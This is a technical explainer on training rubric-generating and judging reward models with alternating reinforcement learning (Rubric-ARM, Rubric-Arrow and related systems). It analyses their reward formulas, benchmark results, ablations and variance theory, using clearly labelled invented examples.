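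Here ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28, so until the model samples again, the training objective doesn't increase further if a token from a successful response becomes more than 28% more likely, or one from an unsuccessful response more than 20% less likely.

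The last term discourages the model π from moving away from a reference model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Both systems use β = 0.001, so a divergence of 10 gives a penalty of only 0.01. Advantages are typically around 1, so the penalty does little to hold either model near its starting point. The clipping, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a single pass over the data also limit how far the models move.

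Xu and colleagues don't specify whether π₀ is the warm-up model throughout or a new copy made each round. If it is a new copy, even this weak penalty doesn't count how far the model moved in earlier rounds.

Both systems start from Qwen-3-8B and sample at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Their settings differ mainly in batch size.

| Setting | Rubric-ARM generator | Rubric-ARM judge | Rubric-Arrow generator | Rubric-Arrow judge |
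|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs sampled | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Length limit (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Batch size | 288 | 224 | 64 | 32 |

### Order and data

Xu and colleagues train the judge first in every round. They reason that an unreliable judge rewards rubrics partly at random, so the generator should be trained only after the judge has improved. They support this order with a mathematical argument and an experiment in which reversing it lowered accuracy.

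They also split the general-domain portion of OpenRubrics into equal, non-overlapping parts and use a new one for each round, so the judge can't rely on pairs it memorized in an earlier round. Within a round, however, both phases use the same part, so the judge grades the generator's rubrics on pairs whose labels it has just trained on. If it has memorized some of those labels, it will reproduce them whatever the rubric contains, and those pairs will give the generator no signal. A single pass over the data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

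### How Rubric-Arrow scores one answer

Rubric-ARM's judge picks the better of two answers, which matches the form of the preference labels. Rubric-Arrow's judge has to score each answer without seeing the other, and the labels don't give a correct score. Jiang and colleagues therefore sample scores for the two answers separately and reward the judge when the preferred answer scores higher.

The score is the weighted average introduced earlier, but it uses the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false" in place of each yes/no verdict. Scores range from −1, when the judge is certain the answer fails every criterion, to 1, when the judge is certain the answer meets them all.

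The judge writes its explanation before each verdict, so the margin measures its confidence given the explanation it has just written. If the judge miscounts the sentences in an answer, it may be confidently wrong about whether the answer meets a length limit. Repeated judgements of one answer can therefore produce quite different scores, and the judge phase uses that variation.

Unlike the formula, the code published on the released model's web page, OpenRubrics' *RubricARROW 8B Judge*, adds up the weighted margins without dividing by the total weight. This affects comparisons between prompts, since a rubric with more criteria can produce larger scores, but not the ranking of two answers under the same rubric, because both scores would be divided by the same number.

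The warm-up also changes, because a judge can't learn to assess a single answer from stored pairwise judgements. Jiang and colleagues kept the OpenRubrics rubrics and had GPT-5-mini judge each answer against them. They discarded any pair in which the preferred answer didn't get the higher total score, then fine-tuned both models on the rest.

### Rubric-Arrow's judge reward

In the judge phase, the frozen generator again supplies one stored rubric per prompt. The judge scores each answer n times. Let s⁺ₘ be the m-th score of the preferred answer and s⁻ₘ the m-th score of the rejected one, with s̄⁺ and s̄⁻ as the averages. The rewards are:

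- for a judgement of the preferred answer, 1 if s⁺ₘ > s̄⁻, otherwise 0;
- for a judgement of the rejected answer, 1 if s⁻ₘ < s̄⁺, otherwise 0.

All 2n rewards form a single GRPO group. Judgements that score the preferred answer high or the rejected answer low become more likely. The judge's input doesn't show whether an answer is the preferred or the rejected one, so the judge can earn reward consistently only by assessing the answer's quality.

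Jiang and colleagues reduce noise by comparing each score with the other answer's average score. If they compared individual scores, a sound judgement could go unrewarded because it happened to be paired with an unusually high score for the other answer.

This reward has no format term. A program computes the score from the judge's verdicts on the criteria, so the judge can't declare a winner that contradicts those verdicts, as Rubric-ARM's judge can. The judge can still get a criterion wrong, and it earns reward for the error if that moves the score in the right direction.

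### Rubric-Arrow's generator reward

In the generator phase, the frozen judge scores both answers under each sampled rubric. A rubric counts as correct if the preferred answer gets the higher score. The reward is:

- 1.1 for the shortest correct rubric, provided that the correct rubrics in the group average at least five criteria;
- 1 for any other correct rubric;
- −1 for an incorrect rubric, including one that produces a tie.

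Jiang and colleagues introduce this reward as a penalty on rubrics that are unnecessarily long or repetitive. In practice, they only count criteria, so a short rubric that makes the same point twice can still earn the bonus.

Giving an incorrect rubric −1 here, rather than 0 as in Rubric-ARM, has no effect by itself. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Only the brevity bonus changes the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation can greatly amplify it. If all six rubrics in a group are correct and one is the shortest, the rewards are 1.1 and five 1s, which gives the shortest rubric an advantage of 2.24 and the others −0.45. A rubric that is the only correct one among six also gets 2.24. GRPO therefore reinforces brevity on easy prompts as strongly as it reinforces correctness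 on hard ones.

The five-criterion condition is meant to stop rubrics from becoming too short, but it applies to the average across the correct rubrics in a group. If the correct rubrics have two, eight and eight criteria, the average is six and the two-criterion rubric earns the bonus. The incentive to shorten rubrics ends only when the correct ones average fewer than five criteria.

### One preference pair, with invented numbers

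This example and its numbers are invented. A user asks for a two-sentence apology to a neighbour for a noisy party. Answer A is a plain apology in two sentences. Answer B is warmer but has three. The label marks A as better.

In Rubric-Arrow's judge phase, the stored rubric has one hard rule, that the answer is exactly two sentences (weight 3), and two principles, that it takes responsibility and has a warm tone (weight 1 each). The judge scores each answer three times. In its first judgement of answer A, the margins are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the score is (3 × 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.80.

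| Judgement | Two sentences | Responsibility | Warm tone | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A, second | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1 |
| A, third | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B, first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B, second | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 1 |
| B, third | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 1 |

A's scores average 0.50 and B's average 0.10. The first two judgements of A earn reward because they are above 0.10, and the last two of B earn it because they are below 0.50. The judge miscounted the sentences in both judgements that earn nothing. The four successful judgements get an advantage of 0.71 and the other two get −1.41, so the update makes miscounting less likely. It also makes the rest of those two judgements less likely, although the judge assessed responsibility and tone in them much as it did in the other four.

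Rubric-ARM's judge would instead compare A and B directly, seven times, using the same rubric. If it correctly chose A five times and wrongly chose B twice, with every judgement in the right format, each correct judgement would get an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58.

In the generator phase, the judge stays frozen and the generator writes new rubrics from the request alone. The example uses four rubrics instead of six to keep the table short.

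| Rubric | Criteria | Score of A | Score of B | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for concision, omits the two-sentence limit | 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Makes the two-sentence limit a hard rule | 5 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Asks for detail and vivid language | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Asks only for sincerity and warmth | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1 | −1.00 |

The two correct rubrics average six criteria, so the bonus applies and goes to the five-criterion rubric with the two-sentence limit. The three-criterion rubric is shorter but gets −1 because it ranks B higher. GRPO therefore makes the two correct rubrics more likely and the other two less likely. If Rubric-ARM's judge picked the same winners, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1.

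The concision rubric leaves out the user's only explicit requirement. It ranks A higher because A is shorter, and by only 0.10, compared with 0.80 for the rubric that states the limit. Rubric-ARM reinforces the two rubrics equally, and Rubric-Arrow favours the one that states the limit only slightly, because of that rubric's length. Neither reward depends on the size of A's lead or the reason for it. The concision rubric would lose its reward only on other pairs, such as a preferred answer with two long sentences and a rejected answer with three short ones.

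## How much does joint training improve the reward model?

Alternating reinforcement learning raises preference accuracy by about four to five points over supervised training alone. Rubric-ARM averages 74.8% on the tests that Xu and colleagues used, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, whose generator and judge learned separately. Rubric-Arrow averages 73.1%, compared with 69.3% for the same two models after the supervised warm-up alone. These comparisons measure the effect of adding a reinforcement learning stage that trains both models, but they don't show how much accuracy would have risen if only one had trained.

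### Accuracy on preference pairs

Both papers report the same ten scores. Three of the tests are new here. FollowBench is another instruction-following test, PPE-IFEval contains pairs of answers to prompts whose instructions can be checked, and HelpSteer3 contains human-labelled preferences on a variety of tasks. In the last row of the table, the system judges each pair five times and takes the majority verdict.

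| Test | Qwen-3-8B, prompted | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | Rubric-Arrow, warm-up only | RIFL | Rubric-Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 73.9 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 63.6 | 74.1 | 79.6 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| FollowBench | 63.0 | 76.1 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| PPE-IFEval | 53.8 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| InfoBench | 74.6 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
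| IFBench | 55.6 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 68.2 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 64.2 | 65.7 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | 21.9 | 34.4 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 56.6 | 82.2 | 89.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.8 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| **Average** | 58.9 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| **Average, five votes** | – | 73.0 | 76.2 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 75.6 |

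Most of the improvement over the prompted model comes from supervised training. Learning to imitate stored rubrics and judgements raises the average from 58.9% to 70.1%, a gain of 11.2 points, and Rubric-ARM's reinforcement learning stage adds another 4.7 points.

Rubric-ARM beats Rubric-RM in every row, by between 0.5 points (IFBench) and 9.6 points (FollowBench). FollowBench, Precise IF and Focus together account for just over half of the average gain. The 7.5-point gain on Precise IF corresponds to only 12 prompts.

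Of the ten tests, HelpSteer3 is probably the closest to measuring performance on non-verifiable tasks, because its labels come from people's preferences. Rubric-ARM gains 2.8 points there and Rubric-Arrow gains 2.7 over its warm-up, both less than their average gains. Their scores of about 70% are also slightly below the 71.4% that Xu and colleagues got by prompting GPT-4.1-Mini to write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to apply them. Averaged over all ten tests, however, both score higher than the prompted pair, which gets 71.3%.

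Part of Rubric-ARM's gain comes from steadier judgements. Its judge samples its output, so it can judge the same pair differently each time, and voting averages out some of that variation. Five votes raise Rubric-RM from 70.1% to 73.0%, over half the gain from the reinforcement learning stage. When both systems use voting, Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM shrinks from 4.7 points to 3.2. Voting barely changes Rubric-Arrow's lead over its warm-up, from 3.8 points to 3.6, so steadier judgements explain little of that gain.

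Rubric-ARM is also faster than Rubric-RM, taking 33.5 seconds to process 100 RewardBench 2 prompts compared with 105.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter rubrics.

### Accuracy on creative writing

Xu and colleagues also tested the reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, which covers eight kinds of writing. None of the trained reward models had training data from this domain. Rubric-ARM agreed with the benchmark's label on 63.2% of pairs and Rubric-RM on 60.3%, compared with 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus, which was prompted to judge but not trained for it.

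| Kind of writing | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Promotional | 58.5 | 63.1 |
| Non-fiction | 57.9 | 65.8 |
| Fiction | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| Humour | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Poetry | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Scripts | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Role-play | 55.2 | 55.2 |

The largest gains are in functional writing and non-fiction. Fiction improves by 2.6 points, and scripts and role-play don't improve. Poetry improves by four points, but that may come from a single pair, because nearly all the poetry scores in the paper are multiples of four, which suggests a set of about 25 poems.

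Rubric-RM's reported overall score of 60.3% looks too high, because the plain average of its eight category scores is 58.8%. Weighting the categories by number of pairs wouldn't explain the difference, since poetry is the only one above 58.5% and seems to be one of the smallest. Rubric-ARM's plain average is 62.7%, so its advantage on this test may be closer to four points than three.

### Sensitivity to answer order

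Xu and colleagues measured position bias by running six of the tests with the answers in their original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random mix of the two. They calculated the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on each test. The average gap was 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM, 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22.1 for RRM-7B, a judge that writes no rubric. On PPE-IFEval, RRM-7B scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other.

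Xu and colleagues credit the shuffling of answers during the judge phase. That could explain the difference between Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, but Rubric-RM was already fairly stable without reinforcement learning. The measure can also miss some bias. If reversing the order of the answers turns ten correct verdicts into errors and ten errors into correct verdicts, accuracy stays the same even though the judge changed its verdict on 20 pairs.

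### Rubric-Arrow, its warm-up and RIFL

Xu and colleagues don't report results for Rubric-ARM's own warm-up models, so Rubric-RM has to serve as the baseline instead. Jiang and colleagues do report results for Rubric-Arrow's warm-up, so their comparison shows more clearly what the reinforcement learning stage adds. Accuracy rises in all ten rows, with the largest gains on Chat Hard (8.2 points), Focus (7.5) and InfoBench (6.2). On FollowBench, where Rubric-ARM gained most over Rubric-RM, it rises by only 0.4 points.

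RIFL comes from He and colleagues' 2025 work on rubrics for instruction following. Jiang and colleagues cite it as an example of training that relies on a frontier model as the judge. They list RIFL among their trained baselines but don't specify whether its generator, its judge or both were trained for this comparison.

Rubric-Arrow's average is 1.4 points above RIFL's, mainly because of its results on Chat Hard, Focus and InfoBench. RIFL does better on FollowBench, PPE-IFEval, IFBench and RewardBench Chat, so its weakness isn't in following explicit instructions. Rubric-Arrow is therefore competitive with another trained system, but RIFL's training is unclear, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of joint training.

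### Format reward, brevity bonus and scoring rule

Xu and colleagues retrained Rubric-ARM without the format reward, which the judge receives for addressing every criterion. Average accuracy across the ten tests fell from 74.8% to 72.6%. About three quarters of that drop comes from Precise IF, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. Accuracy on the other nine tests fell by an average of 0.6 points, though it rose slightly on four of them.

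With five votes, the version without the format reward recovers to 43.8% on Precise IF, and its overall average is only 0.7 points below the full system's. The format reward therefore seems to matter most for making a single judgement reliable.

Removing the brevity bonus from the generator's reward lowered Rubric-Arrow's average from 73.1% to 72.3%. Chat Hard and PPE-IFEval account for about four fifths of the loss, while FollowBench, IFBench and Precise IF improved. This is weak evidence that shorter rubrics lead to better judgements, but a bonus that shortens rubrics without lowering accuracy would save computation.

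The scoring rule has a much larger effect than either reward. Based on the counts given earlier, replacing yes/no verdicts with probability margins adds about 20 points on InfoBench and 14 on IFBench, though even with margins the IFBench result is about what random guessing would give. Jiang and colleagues compared the rules on a judge that was already trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with margins produces a better judge than training with yes/no scores.

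### Policies trained by DPO

A more accurate reward model is useful mainly if it trains a better policy. Both teams tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs that each reward model labelled. In iterated DPO, the updated policy writes new answers, the reward model labels them, and training repeats.

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's. Their row in the table below averages scores from both tests, with and without corrections for style or length. Each cell gives the score after one round of DPO, then after iterated DPO.

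| Test | Before DPO | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | Rubric-Arrow, warm-up only | Rubric-Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 79.5 / 79.4 | 80.4 / 80.8 | 78.0 / 79.4 | 80.7 / 80.3 |
| InfoBench | 78.1 | 83.0 / 83.3 | 83.7 / 85.0 | 82.3 / 82.4 | 83.6 / 83.7 |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | 41.0 | 48.6 / 51.3 | 51.7 / 53.4 | 47.4 / 49.4 | 50.7 / 53.0 |
| WildBench | 48.7 | 53.6 / 54.0 | 53.7 / 55.7 | 51.8 / 53.2 | 53.6 / 55.2 |

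Policies score higher in every comparison when the reward model's rubric generator and judge are trained jointly, but often by a point or less. On WildBench, one round of DPO raises the policy's score from 48.7 to 53.6 with the separately trained Rubric-RM and to 53.7 with the jointly trained Rubric-ARM, so separate training provides nearly all of the benefit. The gain from joint training is clearest on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where Rubric-ARM leads Rubric-RM by 3.1 points after one round and by 2.1 after several.

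Iterated DPO widens Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM on WildBench to 1.7 points, but little of that comes from creative tasks. The Rubric-ARM policy beats the Rubric-RM policy by 2.7 points on maths and 2.4 on coding, but by 1.0 on planning and 0.3 on creative tasks. The iterated Rubric-Arrow policy scores 56.4 on creative tasks, below the Rubric-RM policy's 57.0.

On the Creative Writing Benchmark, one round of DPO raises the policy's score from 37.4 to 37.5 with Rubric-RM, 39.0 with Rubric-ARM and 39.8 with Rubric-Arrow. After iterated DPO, the scores are 38.8, 39.3 and 40.5, respectively. Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM falls from 1.5 points to 0.5 with more rounds, whereas on WildBench it grew. Differences this small could easily change sign in another training run.

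### Policies trained by online GRPO

In online training, the reward model scores answers while the policy is learning. Since Rubric-ARM can only compare answers, Xu and colleagues have the policy write one reference answer by greedy decoding and then sample several others. The judge compares each sampled answer with the reference in both orders, and the sampled answer earns half a point for each win.

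Online training with the jointly trained rubric generator and judge raised the policy's average across IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval from 46.8 to 55.4. Training with the single-model RM-R1 reached 52.3. Xu and colleagues didn't run Rubric-RM in this experiment, so the results can't show what the alternating stage adds to online training.

Jiang and colleagues compared a policy trained with Rubric-Arrow's warm-up models to one trained with the full system, which adds an alternating stage. Averaged over IFEval and AlpacaEval, the policy scored 56.1 before training, 63.6 with the warm-up models and 65.4 with the full system. The warm-up models provided 7.5 of the 9.3 points gained. The alternating stage does seem to reduce the reward for length, since it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 44.9 to 49.3 while the uncorrected score fell slightly, from 51.4 to 50.9.

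Rubric-ARM did less well in a later retest by Liu and Wang, which used a different mix of policy tests. With DPO, the policy averaged 55.5 when trained with Rubric-ARM and 55.1 with Rubric-RM. With GRPO, the Rubric-ARM policy scored 51.8, below the untrained policy's 53.9 and the Rubric-RM policy's 55.1. Higher preference accuracy alone therefore does not guarantee a better policy.

### How reliable are these gains?

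Neither paper reports how much its results vary between training runs. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) provides a rough guide, because it reports results for a different rubric system trained on 8-billion-parameter models with three random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 to 0.5 points for averages over four tests and up to 1.3 points for single tests. If Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow vary by similar amounts, their average gains of 4.7 and 3.8 points are too large to be due to chance. The 0.8-point gain from the brevity bonus and many of the policy gains are much less certain.

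Scores also vary when the same models judge the same pairs again. Rubric-Arrow scores 82.1% on InfoBench and 68.2% on IFBench in the main results, but its counts in the analysis of ties work out to 83.6% and 70.9%. Voting usually helps, but without the brevity bonus, taking five votes lowered Precise IF accuracy from 43.9% to 38.1%.

Two of the ten tests, FollowBench and InfoBench, use answers from the judges' own model family. These benchmarks were designed to test single answers, so both teams sampled pairs of answers from Qwen-3-8B or Qwen-3-14B and used each benchmark's checker to find broken constraints. This could favour judges built on Qwen-3-8B over judges built on other models. It matters less in the comparisons with Rubric-RM and the warm-up, which have the same base model. Without these two tests, Rubric-ARM's gain falls from 4.7 points to 4.0, and Rubric-Arrow's rises from 3.8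 to 3.9.

The choice of tests matters more. Liu and Wang compared Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM on two sections each of RubricBench and JudgeBench, which neither original paper used. Rubric-ARM was 1.9 points better on RubricBench's chat prompts but 3.3 points worse on its instruction-following prompts. On JudgeBench, it was 1.3 points worse on knowledge and 0.2 points worse on reasoning. Averaged over the four sections, Rubric-ARM scored 55.8% and Rubric-RM 56.6%. The instruction-following section has only 123 prompts, so these results aren't good evidence that alternating training made the reward model worse, but they do show that a gain of four to five points can't be assumed on other tests, particularly on pairs selected for difficulty.

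The two main results, from Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow, aren't independent replications. Six of the eight people who wrote the Rubric-Arrow paper also worked on Rubric-ARM, and the two systems share their base model, training data and most of their tests. All seven people who worked on Rubric-RM, the main baseline, were also on the Rubric-ARM team. Liu and Wang worked on all three systems. This overlap doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a shared choice of data or tests would affect both results in the same way.

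### Reinforcement learning or joint training?

Rubric-RM and Rubric-Arrow's warm-up models received only supervised training, whereas the full systems add reinforcement learning and apply it to both the rubric generator and the judge. The gain over these baselines might therefore come from using reinforcement learning, even on just one of the two models, or it might depend on training both.

A four-way comparison would separate these explanations. Starting from the same warm-up models, one would train neither model, only the generator, only the judge, or both. Jiang and colleagues' results fill in two of the four cells:

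| | Judge after warm-up | Judge after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator after warm-up** | 69.3 | not reported |
| **Generator after reinforcement learning** | not reported | 73.1 |

The extra benefit of training both is then

interaction = both − generator only − judge only + neither

Suppose, as an invented example, that training only the generator gave 70.8% and training only the judge gave 71.6%. The gains of 1.5 and 2.3 points would add up to the full 3.8, so the interaction would be zero. Training both would still be worthwhile, but training one would not have made training the other more effective. If training either model alone gave only 70.0%, the separate gains would total 1.4 points, and the other 2.4 would come from training both together.

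A fair experiment would also have to match the amount of training. Alternating training updates two models, so training only one of them for the same number of updates as it gets in the full system would use less computation. The experiment would also include a single-model run with the full computation budget.

Even a positive interaction wouldn't show that the models need to be trained in alternation. A fifth condition could test this by training each model against the other's frozen warm-up version, then pairing the two trained models. If that pair performed as well as the full system, one round of separate reinforcement learning would be enough.

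Replacing one model in a jointly trained pair with its warm-up version would take less compute, but it would not measure the effect of training the other model alone. The trained judge has learned from the trained generator's rubrics and may do worse with the warm-up generator's, so its score in the mixed pair could understate what training the judge alone would achieve.

Rubric-ARM also lacks results with only the generator or only the judge trained. The ICML version by Xu and colleagues has the same ablations as the preprint, one that removes the format reward and one that reverses the order of the two phases. Both ablations still train the generator and the judge. No later paper appears to have run the missing tests on either system.

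### Evidence from related systems

ReVeR offers some evidence on how much training only the generator helps. Reinforcement learning against a frozen judge raised its average accuracy by one point, but the gain shrank to 0.3 points (73.5% to 73.8%) when each answer was judged five times. That is well below the gains of Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow, but ReVeR differs from them in too many other ways for its result to fill the empty cell.

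C2 comes closest to the full four-way comparison. Kawabata and Sugawara began by sampling 16 rubrics for each preference pair from an untrained model. They measured how each rubric r changed that model's confidence in the labelled winner, using the margin

m(r) = log P(labelled winner | r) − log P(other answer | r)

A rubric counted as helpful if it produced a positive margin higher than the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if it produced a negative margin lower than the margin without a rubric. The generator then learned by DPO to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair to the most misleading one. The judge learned by GRPO to pick the labelled answer and to recognise misleading rubrics. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

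Kawabata and Sugawara then replaced the trained generator or the trained judge with a simpler version. The table shows accuracy for two base models, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

| Trained with C2 | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.6 | 80.5 |
| Generator only | 62.7 | 81.2 |
| Judge only | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Both | 64.5 | 83.5 |

Training both the generator and the judge gives the best result for each base model. With Qwen3-8B, the separate gains are 0.7 and 1.5 points and the combined gain is 3.0, about 0.8 more than their sum, though variation between training runs could produce a difference of that size. With Tulu3, the separate gains are 4.1 and 4.7 points but the combined gain is only 5.9, less than their sum. The two kinds of training seem to fix many of the same errors in this case, because a better generator writes fewer misleading rubrics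 for the judge to reject.

The comparison is an imperfect substitute for the missing experiment for two reasons. C2's generator reads both answers before writing a rubric, unlike the generators of Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow. Also, in the rows without a C2-trained judge, the judge had already been trained with reinforcement learning, though without rubrics. The "neither" row therefore starts from a stronger judge than a supervised warm-up would produce, which probably makes the judge's contribution look smaller.

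C2 also trains each model only once, on rubrics from the untrained base model, so neither the generator nor the judge learns from the other's updated version. Training both still raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 points over training just one, so some of the benefit of training both doesn't depend on alternating between them.

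## Does taking turns make the training stable?

Training the rubric generator and the judge in turns is meant to give each model a fixed target while it learns. No published experiment appears to compare this with updating both at the same time, so its effect on stability is largely untested. The support for it is mostly theoretical, and the closest experiments use other kinds of model pairs.

### Two moving targets

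A rubric earns reward when it leads the judge to pick the labelled winner. If the judge is changing too, a rubric that earned reward a few updates ago may no longer do so. Likewise, the judge learns to apply the generator's current rubrics and soon has to apply different ones. Xu and colleagues call this non-stationarity and give it as their reason for updating one model at a time.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The generator can write terse or detailed rubrics, and the judge can read them loosely or literally. Accuracy depends on the combination:

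| | Loose judge | Literal judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Terse rubrics** | 80% | 60% |
| **Detailed rubrics** | 60% | 80% |

Training starts with a generator that writes terse rubrics and a judge that reads them literally, and accuracy is 60%. Either model could raise accuracy to 80% by changing while the other stayed the same. If both change at once, the generator writes detailed rubrics, the judge reads them loosely, and accuracy is 60% again.

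The problem is milder in practice because real updates are small. Both models earn reward for the same thing, so if each makes a small enough update in the direction that most improves its own reward, joint accuracy rises even when they update at the same time. In the example, accuracy rises to 70% when each model uses its new habit half the time. Any slight difference between the models then pushes the pair towards one of the 80% combinations.

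DeepSeek-GRM is a single model that writes principles and then judges by them, and it learns both skills at once from one reward. Simultaneous learning therefore does not always fail, but the risk is greater when updates are large or based on noisy estimates.

### How noisy is each phase?

Xu and colleagues base their theory on this noise. Reinforcement learning uses sampled outputs to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change a model's parameters to raise its expected reward. In the simplest method, the estimate from one output is that output's reward multiplied by its score function, the direction that most increases the output's log-probability. The variance of the estimate measures how much it changes from one output to the next.

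As before, p(r) is the probability that the judge picks the labelled winner when it uses rubric r. The generator's score function for that rubric is uᵣ, and the judge's score function for the correct verdict is uⱼ. When the judge trains on a stored rubric r̄, Proposition 5.1 gives

Var(judge) = p(r̄)(1 − p(r̄)) · ‖uⱼ‖²

For given gradient sizes, this is largest when the judge is right half the time. When the generator trains against a frozen judge, Proposition 5.2 gives

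Var(generator) = E[ p(r)(1 − p(r)) · ‖uᵣ‖² ] + Var[ p(r) · uᵣ ]

The first term is noise from the judge, which can reach different verdicts with the same rubric. The second arises because different rubrics push the generator's parameters in different directions.

In the earlier example, two rubrics are equally likely, and the judge is right 90% of the time with rubric A and 50% with rubric B. Suppose the generator has one parameter, with a score function of +1 for A and −1 for B. The judge's noise contributes (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17 to the variance of the generator's gradient estimate. The products p(r)·uᵣ are 0.9 and −0.5, and their variance adds 0.49, for a total of 0.66. A judge with a gradient of size 1 and a fixed rubric has an average variance of only 0.17, so the generator would need about four times as many samples to get an equally steady estimate.

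Theorem 5.5 extends this result beyond the example. The generator's variance is higher than the judge's average variance as long as the generator's gradient isn't too small by comparison:

‖uᵣ‖ / ‖uⱼ‖ > √( (1 − p) / (1 − p + C·p) )

C lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the push on the generator varies between rubrics. If p is 0.7 and C is 0.5, the generator's gradient must be more than 68% as large as the judge's.

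Xu and colleagues consider this assumption mild because both models write text of similar length with the same vocabulary, so their gradients should be similar in size. They give no measurements to support it, and their argument doesn't quite match the formula. There, uⱼ covers only the final verdict, given the reasoning before it, but training also updates the reasoning.

### The effect of subtracting the average reward

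The proofs also leave out the baseline, the group's average reward that GRPO subtracts from each output's reward. In the example, the baseline is 0.7, so rubric A's average push becomes (0.9 − 0.7) × 1 = 0.2 and rubric B's becomes (0.5 − 0.7) × (−1) = 0.2. Because the two are equal, the second term disappears and the generator's variance falls from 0.66 to 0.17.

The judge's variance also changes. A score function must average zero over the possible verdicts. If it is 1 for the correct verdict, it must be −9 for the wrong verdict with rubric A, where the judge errs 10% of the time, and −1 with rubric B, where the judge errs 50% of the time.

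| Variance in the example | Generator | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Baseline of 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.64 |

The judge now has the noisier gradient, because its rare errors with rubric A cause very large updates. This reversal depends on the invented gradient sizes, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The example still shows that the gap in Theorem 5.5 depends on the estimator, not only on the two tasks.

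Rubric-ARM's generator phase also differs from the theory in that the judge uses greedy decoding. This removes the judge's noise, so the generator's variance comes only from differences between rubrics.

### Turns compared with simultaneous updates

Theorem 5.5 compares the judge phase with the generator phase, not alternating training with simultaneous training. The same formulas give only a weak argument against simultaneous updates. The generator's variance would still be 0.66 without a baseline, because it depends on the judge's current behaviour and not on whether the judge is about to change. The judge would receive a new rubric each time, which adds the variation between rubrics to its own variance. If its gradient points the same way with both rubrics, its variance rises from 0.17 to 0.21.

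Freezing the generator makes the judge's gradient somewhat steadier, but part of that benefit is only apparent, because the stored rubric was itself sampled at random. A poor rubric misleads the judge in the same way throughout the phase, whereas sampling new rubrics would let such errors average out.

The theorem doesn't settle which model should train first either. Suppose a judge phase raises the judge's accuracy from 90% to 95% with one rubric and from 50% to 85% with the other. Without a baseline, the generator's variance rises from 0.66 to 0.90 because more samples earn a reward. With the average reward subtracted, the variance falls from 0.17 to 0.09, which favours training the judge first. But the gap in accuracy between the rubrics also shrinks, from 40 points to 10, so the generator has less to learn from.

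These results all describe the noise in a single update, so they can't show where the two models will end up after hundreds of updates or whether their behavior will drift along the way.

### The analogy with expectation–maximisation

Expectation–maximisation comes with a guarantee that alternating training would benefit from: each exact round leaves the probability of the observed data the same or higher. Here the observed data would be the preference labels and the hidden quantity would be the rubric. An exact estimation step would calculate how probable each rubric is, given the prompt, both answers and the label:

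P(r | x, y₁, y₂, o⋆) = π(r)·p(r) / Σ π(r′)·p(r′)

This is the posterior, whereas the prior π(r) depends only on the prompt. With the two equally likely rubrics, conditioning on the correct label raises the probability of rubric A from 50% to 0.45 / 0.70 = 64%. The next step would refit the judge, giving rubric A 64% of the weight on that example.

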